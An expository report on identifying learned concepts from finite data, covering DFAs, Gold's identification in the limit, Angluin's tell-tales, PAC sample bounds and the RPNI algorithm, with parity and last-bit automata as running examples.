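# Identifying the Concepts a Neural Network Has Learned from Finite Data

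## What it means to identify a concept

Concept identification is the problem of working out, from a limited number of examples, the rule that determines what belongs to a category. Psychologists were studying how people do this by the 1950s, and computer scientists have had a mathematical theory of it since the 1960s. The problem takes a new form in neural networks, because nobody writes down the rule that a network follows. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match a set of examples, and many different rules usually match the same examples. The network may compute the rule its designers intended, or another rule that agrees with it on every training example. It may also have stored the examples and follow no simple rule.

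### Concepts, hypotheses and examples

A concept can be defined as a set, such as the set of animals that are birds, or as a yes/no function, which returns yes for a robin and no for a bat. *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, a chapter of Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning*, gives both definitions and names the other parts of the problem. The target concept is the one that produced the labels, and the training set is a finite list of inputs with their labels. The hypothesis class is the set of concepts the learner will consider, which may not include the target. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) illustrates the setup with poker. The inputs are all pairs of hands, and the concept is the set of pairs in which the first hand beats the second. A learner could in principle learn this concept from labelled pairs without being told the rules.

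Mitchell's example concerns the days on which a friend enjoys a water sport. Six weather attributes describe a day, which makes 96 possible days, and the hypothesis class contains only the 973 distinct conjunctions of conditions such as "sunny, with a strong wind". After four labelled days, six hypotheses still fit. Mitchell calls the set of remaining hypotheses the version space, and the data have identified the concept when only one remains. All six hypotheses agree on some new days, so the labels of those days are already settled. For other days, three hypotheses give a positive label and three give a negative one, so the label is still undetermined.

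Admitting every possible concept avoids a wrong choice of class but leaves the learner unable to generalise. For 96 days, there are 2^96 possible concepts. For any day outside the training set, each concept that fits the training examples and includes that day is matched by another that differs only on that day, so exactly half of the concepts that fit the examples include it. The examples can therefore identify a concept only in combination with assumptions about which concepts are possible. A concept is identifiable when no other candidate allowed by those assumptions fits the same evidence.

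### Machines with finitely many states

Much of the exact theory concerns concepts whose inputs are strings of symbols. *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems* (Rabin and Scott, 1959) describes a finite automaton as a black box. An operator types in a string, and a light shows yes or no. The box has finitely many states. It begins in a start state, and each symbol moves it to a next state according to a fixed table. The answer is yes if the machine ends in one of its designated accepting states. When the table gives exactly one next state for each state and symbol, the machine is a deterministic finite automaton, or DFA. The concept it computes is the set of strings it accepts.

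Two small DFAs over the symbols 0 and 1 illustrate most of the difficulties. "Parity" accepts the strings with an even number of 1s. "Last bit" accepts the empty string and every string that ends in 0.

| Machine | State | Accepting? | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | even (start) | yes | even | odd |
| Parity | odd | no | odd | even |
| Last bit | zero (start) | yes | zero | one |
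| Last bit | one | no | zero | one |

We can define states by which strings the concept accepts, without referring to a machine. If appending the same suffix to two strings produces one string that the concept accepts and one that it rejects, the suffix is a distinguishing suffix. Any machine for the concept must then be in different states after reading the two original strings, because from the same state it would accept both extended strings or reject both. Two strings with no distinguishing suffix are equivalent.

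By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957, a DFA for a concept exists exactly when the equivalence sorts all strings into finitely many classes. The smallest such DFA, called the minimal DFA, has one state per class and is unique apart from the names of its states. The classes themselves serve as its states, and reading the symbol *a* in the class of a string *s* leads to the class of *sa*. This is well defined because equivalent strings remain equivalent when the same symbol follows both.

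For parity, the strings 1 and 10 are equivalent because both contain an odd number of 1s. The strings 1 and 11 are not equivalent, and the empty suffix is enough to distinguish them. For last bit, 1 and 11 are equivalent, and 1 and 10 are not. Each concept has two classes, so its minimal DFA has two states, but the states record different facts about the string. Some concepts, such as properly nested brackets, have no DFA. After *k* opening brackets, the only run of closing brackets that completes the string has length *k*, so every *k* gives a different class. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) uses the theorem to test whether a trained model treats strings as the true states require.

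### Two concepts that fit the same training set

Now suppose that every training string is a run of 0s, or a run of 0s with a single 1 at the end. Both machines accept strings such as 0, 00 and 000, and reject strings such as 1, 01 and 001. As the table shows, the machines differ only in where they go from the rejecting state, and these strings end as soon as they reach it. Even infinitely many such examples would therefore not distinguish the two concepts. Adding the string 10 would distinguish them, because parity rejects it and last bit accepts it.

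The two disagree on exactly half of the strings of any given length from two upwards, namely those with an odd number of 1s before the final symbol. A random sample of a dozen such strings would almost certainly include one that separates them. The problem is the source of the training strings, and more strings from the same source do not help.

Whether a finite training set can identify a concept depends on the hypothesis class. DFAs with one or two states over 0 and 1 can compute 26 different concepts. The labels of the strings 0...0 and 0...01 rule out all but four of these: parity, last bit, the concept that accepts only strings without any 1s, and the concept that accepts the strings that can be cut into the blocks 0, 10 and 11. The labels of two more strings, 10 and 11, single out one of the four. But if the class includes all DFAs, no finite training set is enough. Rabin and Scott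 prove that for every finite set of strings, some automaton accepts exactly that set, so an automaton that has only memorised the positive examples always fits the training set too.

### Networks and their representations

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. *On Binding Objects to Symbols* (Achille and Soatto, 2022) gives the standard description, in which the input passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by its weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The layers' outputs are called activations. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the network's outputs are from the labels.

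A representation is the vector of activations that the network computes from an input. In a recurrent network, which reads a string one symbol at a time and feeds its activations back in at the next step, this vector corresponds loosely to the state of a DFA. A DFA for parity has two distinct states, whereas a recurrent network has a vector of perhaps hundreds of numbers, and its construction doesn't specify which differences between vectors matter.

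### Four questions in one

"Did the network learn parity?" combines at least four questions: whether the data determine the concept, whether the learner finds it, whether anyone can know that the learner has found it, and whether an observer can read it from the network's internals. Almost any combination of answers is possible.

Whether the data fix the concept depends only on the evidence and the hypothesis class, not on the learner. Achille and Soatto distinguish a dataset, which is finite, from a concept's efflux, which is everything the concept could ever produce. Parity and last bit have different effluxes, so unlimited access to all strings would tell them apart, but the restricted training set does not. In their everyday example, an annotator labels a collection of photographs "kitchen", but the same photographs might all fit "indoors", "furniture" or "white stuff". *Symbol Grounding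 in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) examines whether, in systems that combine a network with logical rules, the true concept extractor (the part that turns raw input into concepts) is the only one that makes the training data most probable. The analysis allows for infinite data, so a failure there cannot be due to a shortage of examples.

Whether the learner finds the concept depends on the learning procedure. It can succeed even when the data do not determine the concept. A learner that happens to try parity before last bit will settle on parity from the ambiguous strings, and will be right if parity was the target. It can also fail when the data are sufficient, because training may reach zero loss by memorisation and some architectures cannot express the concept. Achille and Soatto prove that no feed-forward network (one without feedback) built from the usual components can sort all whole numbers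 into even and odd when each number enters as a single quantity. The inputs for which such a network outputs "yes" form finitely many intervals, so beyond some point its output never changes. They also give a recurrent network that can sort the numbers by flipping a flag as it counts down. The obstacle is therefore specific to an architecture and a way of presenting the input.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes an experiment with real networks that closely resembles the parity and last-bit case. The models trained on 200,000 distinct bracket sequences, each repeated five times. Two rules fit the training data, one requiring the brackets to nest properly and the other requiring equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The test strings, such as ")(", have equal counts but nest improperly. A model that rejects all of them has learned the nesting rule,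 while one that accepts them all has learned to compare counts. This test works because the experimenters knew both candidate rules in advance and could construct inputs on which the rules give different answers.

A learner can find the right concept without being able to confirm that it has. Mitchell describes a simple algorithm, FIND-S, that always outputs a hypothesis that fits the data if the target is in its class and the labels are correct, but it cannot check whether other hypotheses fit as well. Under the same two conditions, a learner that keeps track of the whole version space can detect when only one candidate remains. Testing from outside also depends on assumptions. Rabin and Scott show that two DFAs that compute different concepts disagree on some string shorter than the product of their numbers of states. So a tester who knows that a black box has at most two states can check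 whether it computes parity by trying the fifteen binary strings of length three or less. The same test is impractical for a recurrent network that carries 100 numbers of 32 bits each from step to step, because the network could have as many as 2^3200 states. Without a usable bound, the tester cannot rule out later errors. Achille and Soatto illustrate this problem with a machine that may produce correct digits of π for as long as anyone watches and then go wrong. Even an endless stream of examples does not remove the difficulty, since a learner can settle permanently on the right concept without any sign that it has done so.

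Achille and Soatto doubt that a concept can be read from a learner's internals. They argue that an outside agent cannot tell whether a learner has truly grasped a concept, because the encodings of a concept are not unique and are generally not accessible. Inaccessibility is a weak reason for an artificial network, since anyone who has the weights can compute every activation on any input. Non-uniqueness is a more serious problem. For example, a DFA can compute parity by counting 1s modulo four and accepting on remainders of zero and two. It has four states when two would be enough, and testing its answers cannot reveal the extra two.

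### Target, function and representation

The four questions involve three different objects. The target concept is the source of the labels. The function is what the network computes on all inputs, not only the training ones. The representation is the intermediate result the network uses to compute that function. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) writes the function, or predictor, as a composition *c* ∘ *h*, in which the representation *h* maps an input to a vector and the head *c* maps the vector to an answer. Different pairs (*h*, *c*) can give the same predictor, and therefore the same training loss, so a property of the representation can be inferred from the predictor only if the representation in every pair that gives that predictor has the property.

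For example, two networks can both compute parity on every string but have different representations. The first network's representation holds one number, which records whether the count of 1s so far is odd, and its head reads that number. The second network's representation holds the same number and also the last symbol, which its head ignores. A probe, a small classifier trained to predict a known property from a representation, would recover the last symbol from the second network without error, and an observer who relied only on the probe might conclude that the network had learned the concept "last bit".

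Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, give a larger-scale example of networks that perform the same task in different ways. They designed six algorithms by hand for deciding whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 networks for each. All 600 networks reach at least 96% accuracy, but comparisons of their representations separate the algorithms. On a similarity score from 0 to 1, different sorting algorithms average 0.43 with one another, while sorting and counting algorithms average 0.01. Because accuracy can be as low as 96%, the networks may also differ slightly in the function they compute.

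Interpretability, the attempt to explain what a network computes and how, needs all three objects. The target is the standard by which the network is right or wrong. The function determines what the network will do on untried inputs, which are the only inputs where parity and last bit differ in the ambiguous case above. An engineer would have to examine the representation, or intervene on it, to find out how the network reaches its answers. A correct account of how one of the two parity networks does this can be wrong for the other.

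## Identification in the limit

In 1967, E. Mark Gold published a definition of learning from examples that much of the later theory builds on. Gold had in mind children acquiring a language, so researchers use the word "language", meaning a set of strings, where this report uses "concept". In Gold's definition, a teacher picks a concept from a class that the learner knows and presents examples one at a time, without end, in any order and possibly with repetitions. After each example the learner guesses a concept and gets no feedback. The learner identifies the concept in the limit if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes. It identifies a class if it does this for every concept in the class and every order of presentation.

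*Language Identification in the Limit* (Shafer, 2021), a set of lecture notes named after Gold's paper, illustrates the game with sets of numbers. The teacher reveals that 6, 18 and 60 belong to the set, and the learner guesses the multiples of 6. Then the teacher adds 14, and the learner switches to the even numbers. The next example, 1002, is also even, so the learner has no reason to change.

With labelled data, the teacher must eventually present every possible string and label it as belonging to the concept or not. With positive data, the teacher presents only strings that belong to the concept, and must eventually present all of them. Gold's results for these two kinds of data are very different.

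### Learning by enumeration

A simple learner succeeds with labelled data. It keeps a fixed list of all the concepts in the class and, after each example, guesses the first one that agrees with every label so far.

Suppose the class consists of everything a DFA can compute, and the list begins with "all strings", "no strings", "last bit" and "parity". The target is parity, and the teacher presents the strings in order of length.

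| String | Label | First concept on the list that fits |
|---|---|---|
| empty | yes | all strings |
| 0 | yes | all strings |
| 1 | no | last bit |
| 00 | yes | last bit |
| 01 | no | last bit |
| 10 | no | parity |
| 11 | yes | parity |

No later label can contradict parity, so the guess never changes again. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) give the general argument in *On the Limits of Language Generation*. Let the target first appear at position *z* on the list. Each of the *z* − 1 concepts before it differs from the target on at least one string. The teacher eventually presents that string, and its label permanently eliminates the concept. Since there are only finitely many of these earlier concepts, all of them are eventually eliminated, and from then on the learner guesses the target.

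The proof requires a program that produces the list and a way to decide whether a given string belongs to each concept on it. DFAs meet both conditions. The class of all decidable concepts does not, because any program that lists a decision procedure for every one of them also lists programs that sometimes run forever. Achille and Soatto therefore work with the primitive recursive functions, which are roughly those computed by programs whose loops each have a maximum number of iterations set before the loop starts. The learner must also keep all its data. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) describes a class of only three languages on which any learner that remembers only its last guess fails, because it would have to distinguish four histories using three possible guesses.

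The enumerating learner succeeds even though, as Rabin and Scott showed, no finite training set singles out one concept among all DFAs. Infinitely many DFAs fit the seven labels in the table, and infinitely many will still fit after any number of further labels. The learner picks the first one on its list that fits, so the data only have to eliminate the finitely many wrong concepts that come before the right one. If the teacher breaks the rules and presents only runs of 0s and runs of 0s with a final 1, the learner in the example stays with last bit forever.

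No other learner is uniformly faster than the enumerating learner, meaning never slower and sometimes faster. Achille and Soatto sketch Gold's proof. Suppose a rival has already found the correct concept, *A*, while the enumerating learner still guesses *B*. Since *B* agrees with every label so far, a teacher whose target was *B* could have presented the same examples. The enumerating learner would then already be right, and would stay right, while the rival would be guessing *A*. A learner that lists parity before last bit finds parity at the string 1 instead of at 10, but it needs 10 to find last bit when that is the target.

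This result concerns the number of examples a learner needs and ignores computing time. There are about 10^23 ways to fill in the transition table of a ten-state machine over two symbols and choose its accepting states. A learner that lists machines in order of size must go through all of them before it reaches one with eleven states. Achille and Soatto call the method "utterly useless in practice" and treat it as a standard of what is possible in principle.

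### When only positive examples arrive

Gold proved that no learner can identify the following class if the teacher presents only positive examples, meaning strings that belong to the concept. The class contains the finite concepts *L*₀ = {empty}, *L*₁ = {empty, 0}, *L*₂ = {empty, 0, 00} and so on, where *L*ₙ is the set of strings of at most *n* 0s. It also contains one infinite concept, *L*∞, the set of all strings of 0s.

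The proof constructs a presentation that defeats any given learner. Suppose the learner identifies every *L*ₙ. The teacher repeats the empty string, which is a legitimate presentation of *L*₀, so the learner must eventually guess *L*₀. The teacher then switches to repeating the string 0. The whole sequence is now a legitimate presentation of *L*₁, so the learner must eventually guess *L*₁. The teacher then moves on to 00, and so on. Continued forever, this process presents every string of 0s and nothing else, which is a legitimate presentation of *L*∞. But the learner guesses *L*₀, then *L*₁, then *L*₂, and keeps changing its guess forever. Any learner that can identify all the finite sets therefore fails on the infinite one.

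A learner can identify the class in the limit if *L*∞ is removed, by guessing the smallest *L*ₙ that contains every string it has seen. It can also identify the full class if the strings are labeled. It guesses *L*∞ until a string of 0s is labeled "no", and after that it only has to consider the finite sets. DFAs can compute every concept in the full class, so no learner can identify the class of all DFAs from accepted strings alone.

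The difficulty is over-generalisation. If the learner guesses too large a set, every later positive example will fit it, and nothing will force a correction. Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that this is the only obstacle. She defined a tell-tale of a concept *L* as a finite subset *T* of *L* such that no concept in the class both contains *T* and is a proper subset of *L*. A class is identifiable from positive examples exactly when every concept in it has a tell-tale and some program can list the tell-tales' members. Each *L*ₙ is its own tell-tale, but *L*∞ has none, because any finite set of strings of 0s fits inside some *L*ₙ.

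Shafer proves both directions. Given the tell-tales, the learner guesses the first concept on its list that contains all the examples so far and whose tell-tale has already appeared among them. The target eventually passes this test and continues to pass it. Suppose some earlier concept *K* also passed it forever. Then *K* would contain the whole target, and the target would contain *K*'s tell-tale. By the definition of a tell-tale, the target could not then be a proper subset of *K*, so the two would be the same concept.

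For the other direction, suppose a learner identifies *L*. There must then be a finite sequence of examples from *L* after which no further examples from *L* can change its guess. Otherwise a teacher could present all of *L* while repeatedly inserting examples that change the guess, and the learner would never settle on one. The strings in this "locking sequence" form a tell-tale. If a smaller concept in the class contained them all, the teacher could present the locking sequence and then the rest of the smaller concept, and the learner would wrongly keep guessing *L*.

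*Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) stresses that a computable learner cannot use a tell-tale that no program can find. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) gives a proof in which the learner does not need to know the tell-tales, but it must decide whether infinite sets share infinitely many strings, which membership tests alone cannot determine.

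Many useful classes pass Angluin's test. Every finite class does, since a tell-tale for *L* needs only one string from *L* for each smaller concept, chosen from outside that concept. A learner that considers only machines with at most two states can therefore identify parity from accepted strings alone. The sets "multiples of *k*" also pass, with {*k*} as the tell-tale. Achille and Soatto use these sets to show how enumeration fails on positive data, because the list includes the set of all whole numbers and the learner can never get past it to later concepts. They go too far in presenting the example as a concept that positive examples cannot teach, since a learner that guesses the multiples of the greatest common divisor of the numbers so far will be right as soon as *k* has appeared.

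### Converging without knowing it

A learner that identifies a concept in the limit reaches the correct concept after finitely many examples, but in general it cannot determine when it has done so. In the table above, the learner reaches parity at the sixth string. If the teacher had started with a million strings of 0s, some with a final 1, the learner would have guessed last bit after each one, because none of them contradicts that guess. The learner changes its guess at most *z* − 1 times, but it is not given *z*.

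*Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* (Baccini, Christoff and colleagues, 2025) compares identification in the limit with finite identification, a stricter standard under which the learner can make as many observations as it needs but can guess only once. Finite identification is possible exactly when every candidate has a definite finite tell-tale, a finite set of observations that are all true of that candidate but not all true of any other. Angluin's tell-tales are weaker, because they only have to rule out smaller candidates.

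Their smallest example of the gap has two possible worlds. In one, the learner will eventually observe both *p* and *q*, and in the other only *q*. A learner that assumes the *q*-only world until *p* appears will identify either world in the limit. But if the *q*-only world is real, the learner can never be certain of it, because *p* might still appear.

Even with labelled data, a learner that must consider all DFAs can never be certain that its current hypothesis is correct. If it knows that the target has at most two states, it can conclude from a few labelled strings that the target is parity, and stop. Without that bound, no finite amount of data would justify that conclusion.

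### From Gold's learner to neural networks

Achille and Soatto apply these ideas to neural networks. They call a concept identifiable if no other concept in the class has the same efflux, so unlimited data would be enough to distinguish it from the others. A learner is any function that turns a finite dataset into a program. It "understands" a concept if, as the dataset grows, its output eventually becomes a program for that concept and never changes again. This is the same as Gold's convergence. It describes how a training procedure behaves over a growing series of datasets, so it doesn't directly apply to a single trained network, whose fixed weights either compute the concept or don't.

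Gold's guarantee does not carry over to ordinary training, which adjusts weights in small steps instead of working through a list. Achille and Soatto argue that memorising individual examples lowers the training loss immediately, whereas representing the concept may not help until the network has stored much more information. They model this as a barrier, and the expected time to cross it grows exponentially with its height. Their argument is qualitative, supported by sketched curves rather than measurements, and they say they have found no general way to characterise the concepts that training can reach step by step.

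They also conclude that an outside agent who wants to rely on a learner's understanding must keep testing it, and can treat the concept as understood only until a test fails. The agent cannot avoid this by certifying the training data, because checking that a dataset leads the learner to the right concept requires already knowing the concept. An agent that can choose its tests has an advantage over one that waits for examples, since it can look for inputs on which rival concepts disagree. A known bound on the learner's size removes the need for continuous testing, as with the two-state machine that fifteen test strings can identify. A proof based on the learner's weights might also remove it.

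Achille and Soatto prove that no feed-forward network can sort all whole numbers into even and odd. This is a different kind of limit, on what a network can express at all. The proof treats the number as one real input, *x*, and relies on the fact that the output reaches 0.5, the threshold for "even", on only finitely many intervals of *x*. A theorem of model theory, a branch of logic, guarantees this for any network whose layers use only addition, multiplication, max(*x*, 0) and functions built from the exponential. When max(*x*, 0) is the only non-linear function, there is an elementary reason: the output consists of finitely many straight pieces, and the last piece, which runs on to infinity, can cross 0.5 at most once.

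This argument does not apply to networks that read digits. In binary, a number is even when its last digit is 0, so a network can compute "even" with a single weight on that digit. If a run of *n* 1s stands for the number *n*, the network must compute the parity of the number of 1s. In base three, a number is even when the sum of its digits is even, so every digit matters. How hard the concept is for a network therefore depends on the notation.

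Achille and Soatto acknowledge in a footnote that an architecture looking only at the last digit would work, but say that someone would have to design it by hand because a generic architecture could not learn it with current methods. They give no proof, and the claim is wrong for binary numbers of a fixed length. The last digit alone separates the two classes, and gradient training of a single unit on enough examples will find it. For numbers of any length, a recurrent network only has to replace the stored digit with each new one.

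The proof also depends on the choice of non-linear function, since a unit that computes cos(π*x*) outputs 1 for every even number and −1 for every odd one. The proof excludes only unlimited extrapolation from a single real input. On any bounded range, a large enough feed-forward network of the usual kind can classify every number correctly.

Gold showed that the context-sensitive languages are learnable from labelled data, and that the regular languages (the concepts that DFAs compute) are not learnable from positive examples alone. Achille and Soatto's one-line summary of Gold also needs a correction. They write that he showed the context-sensitive languages to be learnable from observations, but not the regular languages, which omits the difference in data. On the same kind of data, the two results would contradict each other, because the context-sensitive languages include all the regular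 languages, and a learner that identifies every concept in a class also identifies every concept in any subset of it. They separate the two results correctly later in the paper.

### Random examples, several guesses and targets outside the class

Achille and Soatto leave open whether a learner could learn more from positive examples drawn at random than from those chosen by a hostile teacher. Kalavasis and colleagues answer this for examples drawn independently from an unknown distribution that gives positive probability to exactly the strings in the target. They measure the probability that the learner's guess after *n* examples is wrong. Their result covers every countable class except trivial ones, in which no two concepts share a string. If the class satisfies Angluin's condition, some learner's error probability falls almost as fast as e^(−*n*), and no learner can do better. If the class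 violates the condition, then for every learner there is at least one such distribution on which its error probability does not approach zero.

Randomness does not help here because the learner knows too little about the distribution. If 0, 00 and 000 keep turning up and 0000 never does, the concept may stop at 000, or longer strings may be very rare. Shafer points out that people often treat absence as evidence. A child who hears "go" all the time and never hears "goed" eventually stops saying "goed". But that inference depends on how often the child would expect to hear "goed" if it were correct.

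With labels, Kalavasis and colleagues obtain exponential rates for every countable class, and the enumerating learner illustrates why. A wrong concept that disagrees with the target on a fraction *p* of the examples survives *n* random examples with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Parity and last bit disagree on half the strings of any fixed length of at least two, so the chance that both survive ten such strings is less than one in a thousand. If two concepts disagreed on only one example in a million, the learner would need about 4.6 million examples for a 99% chance of seeing one that separates them. The constants in all these rates depend on the unknown distribution, so a learner cannot use them to work out how many examples it needs. Approximate learning avoids this problem by accepting a hypothesis that is only nearly right.

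In *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari (2025) again use positive examples and a target from a known countable class, but let the learner make *k* guesses at a time. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, at least one guess on each list is correct. They prove that this is possible exactly when the class is a union of *k* classes that are each identifiable with a single guess. Two guesses are therefore enough for Gold's class of strings of 0s, because the learner can always guess both *L*∞ and the smallest *L*ₙ that fits the examples so far.

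Their own example is a class that contains the set of all integers and every set that lacks just one integer. One guess at a time is not enough to identify this class, but two are. The first guess is the set of all integers, and the second leaves out the first integer, in some fixed order, that has not yet appeared. If the class also contains the sets that lack two integers, two guesses are no longer enough. DFAs can recognize the corresponding sets of strings of 0s, so two guesses are not enough for the class of all DFAs either. For some countable classes, no fixed number of guesses is enough.

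Nobody tells the learner which guess on the list is right. In ordinary classification this would hardly matter, because the learner could compare its guesses on fresh labelled data. But with only positive examples, the learner can't rule out a guess that contains the whole target concept and more, because every example fits it.

Another way to relax the problem is to give the learner more information about each example. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026) describes work by Peng and colleagues in which each positive example comes with a trace of the computation a machine used to accept it. This makes classes identifiable at every level of the Chomsky hierarchy, the standard ranking of languages from those DFAs accept up to those arbitrary programs accept. *Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces* (2026) gives the exact condition for identification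 when traces are short. A tell-tale then has to exclude only the smaller concepts that produce the same trace as the larger one on every string they contain.

These results all assume that the target belongs to the class. Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju (2026), in *Agnostic Language Identification and Generation*, drop that assumption and allow positive examples from any distribution. They define a concept's error as the probability that a random example falls outside it, and ask the learner to approach the lowest error in the class. If some concept attains that minimum, a learner's excess error can shrink at a nearly exponential rate, even when the class violates Angluin's condition. If concepts approach the minimum but none reaches it, the excess error can shrink arbitrarily slowly. Their example is an infinite random sequence of labels, of which each concept records only a finite beginning, so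 a concept that records more labels can always achieve a lower error.

This goal is much weaker than Gold's, since the set of all strings has zero error and is therefore a correct answer whenever the class contains it. Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju therefore also study a stricter version, in which the learner must find a best-fitting concept that does not contain a smaller concept that fits equally well. The nearly exponential rate still holds if at least one best-fitting concept has a tell-tale made up entirely of strings that the distribution can produce. They also construct a class in which every concept has a tell-tale, but every deterministic learner fails on some distribution, with its chance of success repeatedly dropping to about a half or lower however many examples it sees.

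## How many passive examples are enough

A learner that identifies a concept in the limit cannot determine when it has seen enough examples. In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a weaker goal, for which a learner can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. The examples are drawn at random from a fixed, unknown distribution, each with its correct label. The learner must produce a hypothesis that is probably approximately correct (PAC), meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, it errs on at most a fraction ε of inputs from the same distribution.

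An algorithm PAC-learns a class if it does this for every concept in the class, every distribution, and every ε and δ above zero. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, explains why the definition allows for two kinds of failure. Some inputs may be so rare that only an enormous sample would contain them, so the learner cannot guarantee zero error. The sample may also happen to be unrepresentative, so the learner cannot guarantee success every time.

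### The bound for a finite class

Suppose the class *H* is finite and contains the target. Any learner that outputs a hypothesis consistent with all *m* examples then meets the goal if

*m* ≥ (ln|*H*| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

A hypothesis whose error exceeds ε fits *m* independent examples with probability less than (1 − ε)^*m*, which is at most e^(−ε*m*). There are at most |*H*| such hypotheses, so the probability that any of them fits the whole sample is at most |*H*|e^(−ε*m*). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for *m* gives the bound.

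A DFA over 0 and 1 with *n* states has two outgoing transitions per state, each with *n* possible destinations, and each state either accepts or doesn't. With a fixed start state, that makes *n*^(2*n*) · 2^*n* machines. For ε = δ = 0.05, the bound gives these numbers:

| States | Machines | Natural logarithm | Sufficient examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2^4 · 2^2 = 64 | 4.16 | 144 |
| 7 | 7^14 · 2^7 ≈ 87 trillion | 32.09 | 702 |

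The larger class has more than a trillion times as many machines but needs only about five times as many examples, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the number of machines. The 64 two-state machines compute only 26 different concepts, and counting concepts instead of machines lowers the bound from 144 examples to 126.

For an infinite class, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension replaces ln|*H*|. It is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "yes above *t*" can label a single number either way, but they cannot label a smaller number yes and a larger one no, so their VC dimension is 1. The sufficient number of examples is proportional to the VC dimension divided by ε, up to a logarithmic factor. The class of all DFAs has infinite VC dimension, because every labelling of a finite set of strings has a DFA that fits it. So no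 single sample size works for every DFA and every distribution.

Transformers are the type of network behind current language models. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) gives nearly matching upper and lower bounds on the number of examples they need when the training data include the intermediate steps of each computation. For a transformer with *L* layers and *W* weights, this number grows like *LW* log((*T* + *T*′)*W*), where *T* is the input length and *T*′ is the number of steps. Longer inputs add little to the number, but the guarantee covers only test inputs from the same distribution as the training data.

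### Nearly right and still the wrong concept

Suppose the target is parity, and 99% of training strings are runs of 0s, with or without a final 1. The other 1% are random strings of length ten. Parity and last bit differ on half of these, so last bit has an error of 0.5%, a tenth of the error limit ε = 0.05. The probability that 144 examples include no string on which the two differ is 0.995^144, or about 49%. A learner that then outputs last bit meets the PAC goal but is wrong on half of all strings of length ten.

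With ε set to 0.005, it takes 1,431 examples for the bound to guarantee that "last bit" is excluded. To choose that value of ε, the learner would have to know how rare the separating strings are.

A PAC learner can sometimes get the concept exactly right. Any two concepts in the two-state class disagree on at least one of the fifteen strings of length three or less. If the training strings are drawn uniformly from those fifteen, every wrong hypothesis has an error of at least 1/15, and 108 examples are enough to identify the concept with 95% probability.

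### Samples that force the right automaton

Another kind of guarantee depends on which strings the sample contains, regardless of how they were chosen. Every finite set of labelled strings fits more than one DFA, but some finite sets are enough for a particular algorithm to identify the target. A characteristic sample for a target is a finite set of correctly labelled strings from which the algorithm produces an automaton for exactly that target, even when more correctly labelled strings are added.

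RPNI (regular positive and negative inference), which José Oncina and Pedro García published in 1992, is an algorithm with small characteristic samples. It first builds a tree that accepts exactly the positive examples, with one state for each of their prefixes. It then goes through the states, starting with the shortest prefixes, and tries to merge each one with a state it has already kept. If a merged state has two destinations for the same symbol, RPNI merges those destinations as well. It undoes the whole step if the resulting machine accepts a negative example. If a state cannot merge with any kept state, RPNI keeps it too.

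Suppose the positive examples are the empty string, 0, 11 and 101, and the negative examples are 1 and 10. The tree has six states, each named after the string that leads to it.

| State | Merge tried with | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | empty | Works, and the start state now loops on 0 |
| 1 | empty | Undone, because the machine would accept 1 |
| 10 | empty | Undone, because the machine would accept 10 |
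| 10 | 1 | Works, and 101 merges with 11 |
| 11 | empty | Works, and the second 1 leads back to the start |

The two remaining states form the parity machine. The six strings are a characteristic sample for parity. More correctly labeled examples can't block the three successful merges, which only join strings with the same parity, and the negative examples 1 and 10 will always block the other two merges.

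But given only the ambiguous strings, with the empty string, 0 and 00 as positive examples and 1 and 01 as negative ones, RPNI merges all the states into one with no transition on 1. The resulting automaton accepts only strings without 1s, which is wrong for both parity and last bit.

Every DFA has a characteristic sample for RPNI whose size is polynomial in the number of states, and RPNI runs in time polynomial in the size of its data. But constructing that sample requires knowing the target. With random data, the learner needs enough draws for suitable strings to appear, and it cannot check whether they have. If strings are drawn uniformly from the fifteen short ones, it takes about 37 draws on average to get all six of the strings above.

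### When fitting is the hard part

The PAC bound applies to a learner that can find a consistent hypothesis in its class. RPNI always finds a consistent DFA quickly, but without a characteristic sample that DFA may be much larger than necessary. If the DFA grows as fast as the training set, the bound is not useful, because there are too many DFAs of that size.

In 1978 Gold proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a DFA with at most *k* states fits a given set of labelled strings. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem (one whose running time is bounded by a fixed power of the input size) would prove that P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time can also be solved in polynomial time. In 1993 Leonard Pitt and Manfred Warmuth proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee to find even a larger DFA that fits the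 strings, if its size must be at most a fixed polynomial in the size of the smallest one.

Both results concern learners that must output a small DFA, so they leave open whether some other kind of hypothesis, such as a neural network, could predict the labels. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant ruled this out for efficient learners in 1994, under a stronger assumption. Their theorem, as *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting* (2025) restates it, is that an efficient algorithm that predicts the labels of polynomial-size acyclic DFAs even slightly better than chance would yield efficient algorithms for inverting the RSA encryption function and for factoring certain products of two primes. The same paper shows that learning remains hard even with richer labels that specify which next symbols are possible after each prefix.

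The theorems of Gold and of Pitt and Warmuth assume only that P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved or refuted.

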